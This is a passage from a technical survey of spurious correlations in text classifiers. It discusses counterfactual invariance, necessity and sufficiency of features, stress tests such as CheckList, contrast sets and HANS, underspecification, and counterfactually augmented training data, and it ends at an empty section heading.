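When the label produces the text, the same division works with the arrows between the text and Y reversed. The mixed part can then create an association between Y and Z. Suppose Y is the star rating, Z is the genre, and Adam Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds. Among reviews that mention Sandler, comedies will have better ratings, even if comedies are no better than other films overall.

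### When ignoring an attribute costs nothing

Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z

This means that once someone knows Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't influence, the rest of the text gives no more information about the label. The shoe reviews meet the condition if sentiment is related to votes only because of something like the type of product. They fail it if enthusiasm leads people to write in more detail and that detail attracts votes.

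In the second case, an invariant predictor has to ignore the added detail, even if readers in every shop value it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and show that the most accurate invariant predictor isn't in general the predictor with the best worst-case performance across all distributions that share the same causal graph. The two coincide if the association is purely spurious and some technical conditions hold. Someone who requires invariance to sentiment should therefore know whether sentiment can affect helpfulness, since that determines whether the requirement makes predictions worse.

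A shop might want the invariance anyway, for instance to avoid rewarding flattery. The mathematics defines what it means to ignore Z but can't justify doing so. Veitch and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst as a "problem-specific judgement".

Even naming Z involves a small causal claim, because the analyst also has to decide what changes along with it. Feder and colleagues consider rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" plainly becomes "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if the writer's country influences what the text is about and not just its spelling. Two analysts who name the same Z can therefore disagree about X(z), and so about which models are invariant.

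### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Counterfactual invariance is a much better requirement for actors' names than for negation, because a model that ignored "not" would fail at natural language inference and most other tasks. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that many of the features researchers have called spurious are like negation. They distinguish these features from ones like actors' names using two probabilities from the theory of causation.

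Let X_i be a feature, C the rest of the text, and Y(X_i = x) the label the text would have had if someone had set the feature to x. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y(X_i ≠ x) ≠ y | X_i = x, C = c, Y = y)

and the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y(X_i = x) = y | X_i ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y)

For a text with both the feature and the label y, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature with a random word that fits the sentence would change the label. For a text with neither, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that inserting the feature would change the label to y. Joshi and colleagues average each probability over the contexts in which the feature might appear.

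Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, so the name isn't necessary for the positive label. Putting "Spielberg" into a negative review doesn't make it positive, so the name isn't sufficient either. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both about zero, and the name is irrelevant to the label.

The negation example pairs the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary for the contradiction here. But inserting "not" into other hypotheses often produces no contradiction. For example, "The differential will surprise the bank" is neutral with or without "not".

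Suppose someone replaces "not" in 100 contradictions and 85 stop being contradictions, then inserts "not" into 100 other hypotheses and 30 become contradictions. The probability of necessity (PN) is then about 0.85, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is about 0.3. A good model has to use the presence of "not", but it shouldn't predict contradiction from that alone.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, which would be 0.7 for "not" in this example and about 1 for "Spielberg". They admit that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every feature of language spurious, because context can change the effect of almost any word. PN provides a more useful distinction, since it is low for irrelevant features and high for necessary ones.

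Averages can hide exceptions in both groups. A film's title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" the sentiment depends entirely on the title. Conversely, if the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked that something "will not work", removing "not" doesn't resolve the contradiction, because she is still angry.

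### What debiasing does to each kind

Joshi and colleagues tested whether methods for removing spurious correlations work differently on irrelevant features and necessary ones. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses. Their necessary feature was lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Overlap is necessary because changing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor."

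In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within each group of examples so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. The scores hardly depended on the group for "!!" but differed widely for overlap, where models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed ones. The researchers suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require only knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold, which balancing the labels doesn't teach.

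Another experiment removed the feature from the model's internal representation. The method repeatedly finds and deletes the directions that a linear classifier can use to detect the feature. After about 300 rounds, overlap was largely gone and accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, while removing "!!" did little harm.

They also measured how easily a classifier could recover each feature after three debiasing methods, using a compression score where higher means easier. For overlap, the score was 3.5 before debiasing and between 3.6 and 4.2 after. For "!!", it fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when they balanced the data by dropping examples. The other two methods, which give more weight to examples where the feature doesn't predict the label, left it at 42.9 and 48.5. So the contrast between the two kinds of feature is clear for only one of the three methods.

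Another weakness of the comparison is that the irrelevant feature was an artificial mark, while the necessary one was a natural property of sentences. A synthetic task avoids this by using the same feature in both roles: the presence of the symbol 2 in a sequence of ten symbols. In one version, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, so the 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed that label. As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the 2 became harder to recover from the trained network when it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to recover when it was necessary. This supports the claim that a feature can remain in a model's representation because the model needs it.

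The synthetic task also shows a flaw in the formula for sufficiency. Adding a 2 to a sequence without one flips the label, whether it was 0 or 1. PS therefore equals 1 for both labels, and the spuriousness of the 2, measured as 1 − PS, is zero, although its presence alone needn't predict either label. The formula counts the texts in which adding a feature produces a label but ignores those in which adding it removes that label. This makes 1 − PS a poor general measure of spuriousness, though the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features still holds because it depends on PN.

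Both probabilities also require someone to judge what the label would be after each change, because no dataset contains this information. Joshi and colleagues think domain knowledge is often enough to tell whether a probability is high or low, and otherwise a person must read and label the edited texts.

### Reasons researchers give for calling a correlation spurious

Few researchers use a causal definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers that discuss spurious correlations or shortcuts, and only 12 defined them causally. The rest justified their concern in one or more of four ways, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames.

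| Frame | Papers | Which correlations a model should use | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | Those that hold on unseen data | Which unseen data matter |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | Those that bear on the task | What the task is |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | Those that do no social or ethical harm | Which harms to avoid |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | Those that a person would use | How people do the task |

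Bell and Wang argue that these reasons can conflict with a causal definition. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting up a beach wouldn't change the tide, so the correlation between brightness and tides isn't causal. But the correlation is stable, so a model that predicts tides from moonlight could do fairly well. If "spurious" meant "non-causal", this useful model would count as relying on a spurious correlation.

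A correlation can also be stable but unwanted. Bell and Wang point out that much online abuse is about minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict abuse. A filter that uses this correlation will flag harmless posts in which people mention who they are. Collecting more representative data wouldn't help, because the correlation exists outside the dataset too.

They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what people want from a model and is rarely a property of the data. This conflicts less with Veitch and colleagues' approach than it may appear to. The frames explain why someone would choose a particular Z, and counterfactual invariance defines precisely what it means to ignore Z. For the abuse filter, Z could be the group that a post mentions. We still need causal knowledge to tell whether the group can affect the label, as it would if a remark were an insult only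 when aimed at one group.

Under the most common frame, generalizability, a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold in other datasets. This frame needs causal knowledge, or some substitute for it, to specify which datasets count. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so if a model had to generalize to all of them, every correlation would be spurious. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely state which data they mean, but Veitch and colleagues do. They consider datasets that have the same causal relationships and overall label frequencies but may differ in confounding or selection.

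### Whether causal features transfer better

Experiments pose a stronger challenge. If causal relationships are stable and other associations aren't, a model that uses only the causes of the label should lose less accuracy in a new setting. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had separate domains for training and testing, such as different racial groups for predicting diabetes.

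They sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features qualified, including education and sex. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included those with a plausible or two-way effect, such as obesity. Another six, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

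In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. Their accuracy also fell significantly less than the causal models' did in seven tasks. The causal models did better on this measure only in predicting hospital deaths, and they did so by always predicting the more common outcome. In the five tasks with likely effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms designed to learn causal relationships did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

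Part of the gap is unsurprising because the causal models had so little information. In two hospital tasks they used 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks they essentially predicted the majority label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. In 15 tasks, models using these sets had a loss of accuracy indistinguishable from that of models with all the features, so their lower accuracy brought no gain in stability.

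The theory assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that those causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to refute the theory, but they doubt that these assumptions hold for tables of this kind, and they add that social scientists don't expect them to. For instance, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features labeled causal did not behave like causes. Using Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks, they found that the relationship to the outcome changed most for several of these features. In the income task, the relationship between income and both place of birth and race changed a great deal between domains, while the relationship between income and many non-causal features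 hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels or unmeasured confounders.

The reply explains the result, but much of the practical objection still stands. Nastl and Hardt relied on the best available knowledge about familiar subjects such as income and diabetes. If that knowledge can't identify the stable features, an analyst of a less familiar task is unlikely to do better. And if a feature counts as causal only after someone has checked that its effect is stable, the claim that causal features are stable is true by definition.

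Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome was

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal ones and s is the strength of their link to the outcome. They trained models with s = 1. The model with all the features won when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and the model with only x won when s became −1.

The size of the change that this requires can be worked out. Suppose the training set is large, x and r are uncorrelated with means of zero, and the noise has variance 1. If V is the variance of b·r, the mean squared error in the test data is

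(1 − s)²V + 1 with all the features, and s²V + 1 with x alone

With V = 1, the model with both x and r has an error of 1 if nothing changes and 5 if the link reverses, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases. The model with x alone is better only if s falls below one half, which means the non-causal link has lost more than half its strength. This agrees with the view on both sides that causal features do better only under large shifts. The simulation can't show that non-causal links change that much, because its designers chose s. Since r enters the equation in the same way as x, the result is about stable and unstable features.

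*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives another example in favour of causal models, in which models are trained on an observational study to predict lung cancer risk and then tested on data from a clinical trial. A non-causal model had lower error than a causal one on the observational data but higher error on the trial data. This example is also hypothetical, and a simulation doesn't meet Nastl and Hardt's demand that supporters of causal methods find real datasets where the methods succeed.

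All of this evidence concerns tabular data, and the approach it tests, predicting from causes alone, requires more causal knowledge than counterfactual invariance does. Nastl and Hardt had to sort every feature into causes and non-causes, whereas someone who wants a model of film reviews to ignore actors' names has to make a claim only about names. Counterfactual invariance also allows a model to use effects of the label, such as the words a pleased viewer chooses, which a model limited to causes couldn't use. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore evidence against discarding every non-causal feature, but not against ignoring one well-chosen attribute.

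### Which links are likelier to change

Defenders of the causal view can accept that some non-causal links are stable and still argue that non-causal links are more likely to break than causal ones. This argument relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) sets out. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. According to the hypothesis, a small change in the data usually comes from a change in one or a few mechanisms, while the others stay the same.

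Suppose that 20% of the patients at one clinic have flu, and that the word "fever" appears in 80% of the records of patients with flu and in 10% of the others. At a second clinic, doctors write in the same way, but half the patients have flu. The share of records that mention fever is then 45% instead of 24%, and the share of those records that belong to flu patients is 89% instead of 67%. A description that runs from effect to cause uses both of these shares, so both must be updated for the second clinic, whereas a description that runs from cause to effect needs only a new rate of flu.

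The link between formatting and diagnosis in the hospital example is more fragile because it depends on how many records come from each hospital, how common the condition is at each one, and how each one formats its records. Suppose each of these mechanisms has a 10% chance of changing, independently of the others. A link from direct causes to a label depends on one mechanism, so it has a 10% chance of changing. The hospital link depends on three, so its chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The link in the flu example depends on two, the rate of flu and how doctors write, so its chance is 19%.

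The figures depend on the assumption that all mechanisms are equally likely to change. Moonlight and tides are also linked through a common cause, but the mechanisms that link them hardly ever change. A hospital's house style, however, can change with a new software supplier. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to suspect non-causal links in general, but judging a particular link still requires knowledge of the mechanisms that produce it.

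The hypothesis can also help find the causal direction. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate graph by how many of its mechanisms would have to change between environments. If changes are sparse enough, this score can identify the direction between two variables. In the flu example, the graph with an arrow from flu to "fever" needs one change and the reverse graph needs two. But the method requires records that are labeled by clinic.

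Hidden variables weaken both uses. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes a change in a variable's own mechanism from an apparent change caused by unmeasured confounders or selection. For example, birthplace might affect income in the same way in two states but appear to have different effects because different people move to each state. That could explain some of the shifting features in the income data. The paper assumes that mechanism changes are sparse, meaning that any given mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half. Judging whether this assumption holds for the texts of a particular task requires further knowledge of that task.

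### A ladder of causal knowledge

These definitions can be ordered by how much knowledge they need, from least to most. The order is rough because someone may know how workers wrote a dataset without knowing which attributes matter.

An analyst can state counterfactual invariance by naming an attribute Z, such as cuisine or actors' names, that predictions shouldn't depend on, as long as it is clear what else in the text changes with Z. Naming Z doesn't show whether the requirement is sensible. Requiring invariance to negation, for example, would ruin a natural language inference model.

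Someone who knows whether a feature Z may affect the label Y can separate irrelevant features from necessary ones. For example, an actor's name doesn't affect a reviewer's opinion, but "not" does affect whether two sentences conflict. Eisenstein has this kind of partial causal model in mind, and it covers the food in his pizza grammar. Any fluent reader has this knowledge for most words, but even the shop that runs a review website may have to guess whether a review's sentiment affects its helpfulness.

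**Knowing the causal direction.** The analyst also knows whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the analyst must also know whether confounding or selection links Z to Y. The analyst can't learn the causal direction from the text alone, but can often learn it from the instructions given to annotators. Veitch and colleagues need this knowledge to turn counterfactual invariance into a condition measurable without counterfactual texts.

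A full causal model would be a complete set of equations that could generate X(z) for any text and any attribute, so anyone could check invariance directly and calculate necessity and sufficiency. Nobody has such a model of a natural language. People who edit texts by hand supply small pieces of one when they decide, for example, how a review would have read if the meal had been different.

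## Stress tests

A stress test uses a single causal claim about a task, for example that a place name doesn't affect the mood of a tweet. The tester picks an attribute, edits it in a batch of texts, states what should happen to the predictions and counts how often something else happens. The test doesn't involve looking inside the model, so people can also use it on a commercial system without access to its training data.

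### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing such tests. In one test they swapped the place names in tweets to airlines, so that a customer who wanted JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba now wanted it to be the first to fly to Canada. The place is the attribute Z, and the predicted sentiment should stay the same. If f(x) is the prediction for the original tweet and f(x′) the prediction for the edited one, then

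failure rate = share of tweets for which f(x) ≠ f(x′)

Ribeiro and colleagues counted a changed prediction only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. In November 2019, Google's sentiment service failed on 20.8% of the tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. Adding a random web link or user name also changed 24.8% of Amazon's predictions.

This invariance test checks Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance on a sample of texts, using a hand-made edit in place of the true counterfactual. It needs no labels, because the tester only has to know that the place doesn't matter, not whether the customer is happy. But a model that calls every tweet positive would pass, so the tester also needs a sensitivity test, which changes something that should affect the label Y.

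CheckList covers both kinds and adds simple labelled sentences that each target one skill. In one group, the negation comes at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The three commercial services failed on at least 90% of these sentences, while a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews failed on 7.2%.

Whether an edit belongs in an invariance test or a sensitivity test depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues changed people's names in tweets and in pairs of questions from the website Quora, which the model has to classify as duplicates or not. The failure rates below are for BERT, an early pretrained language model, fine-tuned separately for each task.

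| Task | Change | Correct response | BERT's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a tweet | "Sharon" to "Erin" | Same sentiment | 6.6% |
| Duplicate questions | "Hillary Clinton" to "Nicole Perez" in both questions | Same answer | 11.8% |
| Duplicate questions | "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in one question | Not duplicates | 35.1% |

Each correct response in the table is a small causal claim. For example, a name doesn't affect how pleased a customer is, but whether one question duplicates another depends on who it is about. The edit alone doesn't determine the correct response, but anyone who reads English and knows the task can give it in seconds.

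### Contrast sets and HANS

Specialists can also start from the label and look for an edit that reverses it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In most cases, the people who had built a dataset edited its test examples. A contrast set is a group of such near-copies. For example, one negative review says the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, it "creates a deep connection", the gags are "hilarious" instead of "copious", and the label is positive. Much of the wording stays the same, so a model that relies on the unchanged words will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong.

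BERT, a strong model in 2020, had an accuracy of 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. If the 93.8% also holds for the reviews that the specialists chose to edit, BERT got both versions wrong in almost no pairs, so in nearly all the failures it gave the same answer before and after the edit. The largest fall was on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, where a specialised model that was also strong in 2020 fell from 79.9 to 54.2 out of 100.

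McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, began with a suspected shortcut in natural language inference. They counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in the other 261. A model could therefore do well by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words.

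The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the first entails the second in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right but only between 4% and 16% of the others, depending on the type of overlap, because it predicted entailment almost every time. Unfamiliar sentences alone don't explain this result, since random guessing would have got half of the non-entailed pairs right.

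McCoy and colleagues could find the suspicious pattern of word overlap by counting, but to recognise it as the wrong rule, they had to know that English word order determines who paid whom.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that chance, as well as the training data, plays a large part in whether BERT learns the shortcut that HANS tests for. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not part of training.

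One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.25 a day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10. In the standard model they use, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 36% in the second. Choosing between the two forecasts requires information that early case counts don't provide, such as a doctor's knowledge of how long patients stay infectious.

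D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in language models. They took five copies of BERT, pretrained identically except for the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MultiNLI. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test but varied much more on most of the stress tests. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and HANS score was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was about 0.4 for tests with spelling errors. Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would therefore hardly have helped in getting a good HANS score.

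Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that rival explanations can fit the same data, and these experiments suggest that real training runs end up with different ones. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the result. So, at least for models like BERT, it depends partly on luck whether pretraining favours the right features when several fit the data, as was hoped earlier in this debate.

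Held-out accuracy isn't enough to choose among the 100 models. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that people need better ways to use domain knowledge when they write tests and train models. Eisenstein is one of the paper's many authors, so their conclusion isn't an independent endorsement of his thesis. The experiments don't show that this knowledge has to be causal, but a tester must know what determines the label to write the correct answers to a test like HANS.

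If a model relies on a spurious feature only because its training procedure is underspecified, another model can ignore the feature and score just as well. In a preliminary experiment with a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps and found no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. Ignoring a spurious feature lowers accuracy when the feature really does help prediction in the training data, as with the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions.

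### Sentence patterns in newer language models

A language model trained to follow instructions can learn shortcuts from how people phrase them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models associate grammatical patterns with subject areas. Its opening example is the question "Where is Paris located?" Replacing every word except "Paris" with another of the same part of speech can produce "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that still answers "France" may be responding to the grammatical pattern, or it may just associate Paris with France.

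To separate these explanations, they built the shortcut into the training data themselves. They fine-tuned the openly available OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements about pairs such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely on purpose. For example, a place had "a fundamental association" with its country. Using the genre pattern for a place and its country keeps the meaning roughly the same, so the model should still name the right country.

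The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right 94% of the time with the usual pattern and 40% of the time with a pattern from another kind of fact. If the model had simply memorised the pairs, the pattern shouldn't have mattered. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. When they used random words instead, it fell to 13%, so the grammatical pattern alone wasn't enough to produce the answer. The two smaller models also did much worse with the unfamiliar pattern, and the larger models weren't clearly better than the smaller ones. The experiment shows that these models can learn the shortcut when the training data contain it in a very strong form, but not how often they learn it from ordinary text.

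Shaib and colleagues' tests of models they hadn't trained are harder to interpret. They took prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data, and replaced words with synonyms. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B was right 85% of the time in the subject area they associated with a prompt pattern (in-domain) and 48% of the time outside it (cross-domain). GPT-4o was right 69% and 36% of the time. But they had no direct record of which patterns belonged to which area, so they counted a wording as in-domain if the model answered the original prompt correctly and as cross-domain if it didn't. A wording that confuses a model will probably still confuse it after the synonym swap, so some gap would appear even if grammar played no part.

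The results for OLMo-2-7B also don't match the researchers' description of a grammatical shortcut. They expect a model that relies on grammar to do well in-domain even when the words no longer make sense, but OLMo-2-7B scored 46% with opposites and 15% with random words. By their criteria, this looks more like reliance on particular words.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. A tester using CheckList can say that a reworded question should get the same answer without knowing anything about the training data, but tracing a failure to a spurious correlation requires knowing what the model was trained on. The scores also can't be carried over to the models of 2026, because newer models have replaced these two at the frontier and the study included no reasoning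 models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Its tasks had reference answers to score against, whereas tests of open-ended answers usually compare the responses to paired prompts.

### Doubtful edits and doubtful answers

A model can fail a stress test because an edit changed more than the tester intended. Some of the DROP edits added a step of reasoning, which made the question harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues sorted the edits by type to check this. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps but only 47.3 on those where the order of events had changed, so the extra steps can't explain the whole drop. This sorting is easiest if the editor records the purpose of each edit while making it.

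Testers can also control what else changes. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that still made sense when the subject and object were swapped. This avoided pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could get right using only the fact that books don't read.

It's harder to know what to do when the causal claim is doubtful. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time stamps in the hospital records. They reasoned that the hour of a blood test mostly reflects hospital routine, so a model that had learned about the body should give much the same predictions. But they note that kidney function also varies over the day, so a perfect model might react a little. Their comparison still works because they were testing whether models with similar accuracy would react differently, and the models did. If two models give very different risks for the same patient,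 at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the exact risk.

People may also disagree about the expected answer. Paid online workers agreed with the HANS labels only 76% of the time, compared with 92% for MultiNLI in an earlier study of similar workers. Three people with a background in linguistics reached 97%. The workers' accuracy was similar on the entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%), whereas BERT's mistakes were nearly all on one of the two types. For contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues had some of their team label film reviews that other members had edited. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so BERT's drop isn't a sign that the edited reviews were unclear.

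Testers can avoid some disputes by making weaker claims. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into one label because the two were often hard to tell apart in their sentences. In one CheckList test, the researchers added negative phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets and required only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. Google's service failed 34.6% of the time. However, a low failure rate on an invariance test may mean only that the claim behind the test has exceptions, as with the review that compared a film to *Titanic*.

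### What a pass is worth

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". They can reveal a fault, but a model that passes may still have faults that nobody tested for. The commercial sentiment services in the CheckList study correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the services fair. A model that passes one test also won't necessarily pass another. Across the 100 models in D'Amour and colleagues' study, scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated.

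Testers can respond by writing more tests, and there is some evidence that a list of things to try helps. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model. The six who worked without CheckList wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, while the six who had its list of language skills and some templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. In a separate session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service found many bugs they hadn't known about, although they already tested the service extensively. They also thought of cases that weren't on the list, such as "There was no AC". Recognizing this as a complaint requires knowing that customers expect air conditioning, knowledge that a general list can't supply.

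A model can also learn to pass a test without improving much elsewhere. In an early case of training on examples designed to break a shortcut, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data. BERT's score rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, but its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To find out whether BERT had learned more than the templates, the researchers left some types of sentence out of the added data and tested it on those. Some of what it had learned carried over, but in one case the extra training made BERT worse. Before that training, it had correctly accepted every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". When the added data contained passive sentences only in pairs without entailment, its accuracy on the valid passive pairs fell to 0%. It had probably learned another shortcut,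 that a passive premise never entails anything.

They also tested on a separate set of sentences that compare two things, a construction that doesn't appear in HANS. With the full set of added pairs, accuracy on the comparisons without entailment rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on a new type of sentence is better evidence of what a model has learned than a perfect score on familiar templates, but it doesn't show how accurate the model will be on text from a new source. Veitch and colleagues prove a link between invariance and performance when the data change, but only under certain causal structures.

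## Training on counterfactual examples

Edited texts can be used to train a model as well as to test it. Researchers call training data that includes them counterfactually augmented data. Some edits change the label and hold everything else fixed, such as rewriting a negative film review as a positive one. Others change an attribute Z and keep the label, such as changing the actor's name in a review.

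Eisenstein's pizza grammar shows that these edits can balance the data in the same way. With α at 0.4, a set of 100 sentences has 35 that praise pizza, 15 that criticise it, 15 that praise sushi and 35 that criticise it. Copying every sentence with the food swapped and the label kept adds 15 sentences that praise pizza and 35 that criticise it. The combined set then has 50 of each, so "pizza" no longer predicts the sentiment. Copying every sentence with the food kept and the verdict reversed adds the same numbers.

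The editors produce the same counts using different knowledge. Those who swapped the foods had to suspect that a model might rely on the food, and know that the food doesn't affect the verdict. Those who reversed the verdicts only had to know how people praise and criticise things in English, and didn't need to think about the food. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, see this as the attraction of label edits. Most other methods require someone to specify which spurious correlations a model might learn, while label edits rely on people's knowledge of the features that matter.

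A copy with a new attribute and the old label encodes counterfactual invariance to Z, at least for the values the editor tried. A copy with a new label encodes sensitivity to the words that changed and shows that the unchanged words don't determine the label by themselves.

### Changing an attribute and keeping the label

A classifier of internet comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried to close such gaps using a list of identity terms. The simplest way is to copy each comment, swap one listed term for another and keep the label. But ordinary training scores each text separately, so a model can fit the original well and the copy badly without paying anything extra for the inconsistency. Garg and colleagues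 therefore also tried a penalty on disagreement within a pair:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual training loss, x′ is a randomly chosen edited copy of x, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and g is the model's score before conversion to a probability. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, and a probability of 2% to about −3.9, so the pair above adds about 7.8λ to the loss. The penalty doesn't use the label, because it relies only on the claim that both versions should get the same answer.

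They trained on Wikipedia comments with 35 of the terms and held out others for testing. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability when one term replaces another in short, non-toxic comments from a different forum.

| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Edited copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| One placeholder for all listed terms | 0.000 | 0.090 |
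| Pair penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Adding counterfactual copies hardly helped, and on artificial non-toxic sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. The pair penalty nearly removed the gap for terms on the hand-written list, without making the model worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. For terms that weren't on the list, it removed at most a sixth of the gap.

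The causal claim behind the list is also false for some comments. For example, "That's so gay" is often an insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues expected such cases mostly among toxic comments, so they trained one version with the penalty on non-toxic comments only. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, apparently because the model had come to represent all the listed terms in nearly the same way. Among toxic comments, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model missed. One of the researchers judged that the toxicity depended on which group the comment named in 27 of the 83 and none of the 20.

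An editor also has to decide what else changes with Z. Swapping one word turns "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church", but a proper counterfactual would mention a temple. It is harder to decide whether "congress" should become "parliament" when an American text becomes a British one. Changing only "colors" to "colours" teaches a model to ignore spelling, while also changing "congress" to "parliament" teaches it to ignore which institution the text is about. Both edited copies can keep the original label if the task is to tell complaints from praise. But if the task is to identify the country whose politics an article covers, keeping the original label on the copy with "parliament" adds an error to the training set. Feder and colleagues warn that when annotators settle such cases by intuition, it is hard to establish what robustness the data will provide.

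### Reversing the label

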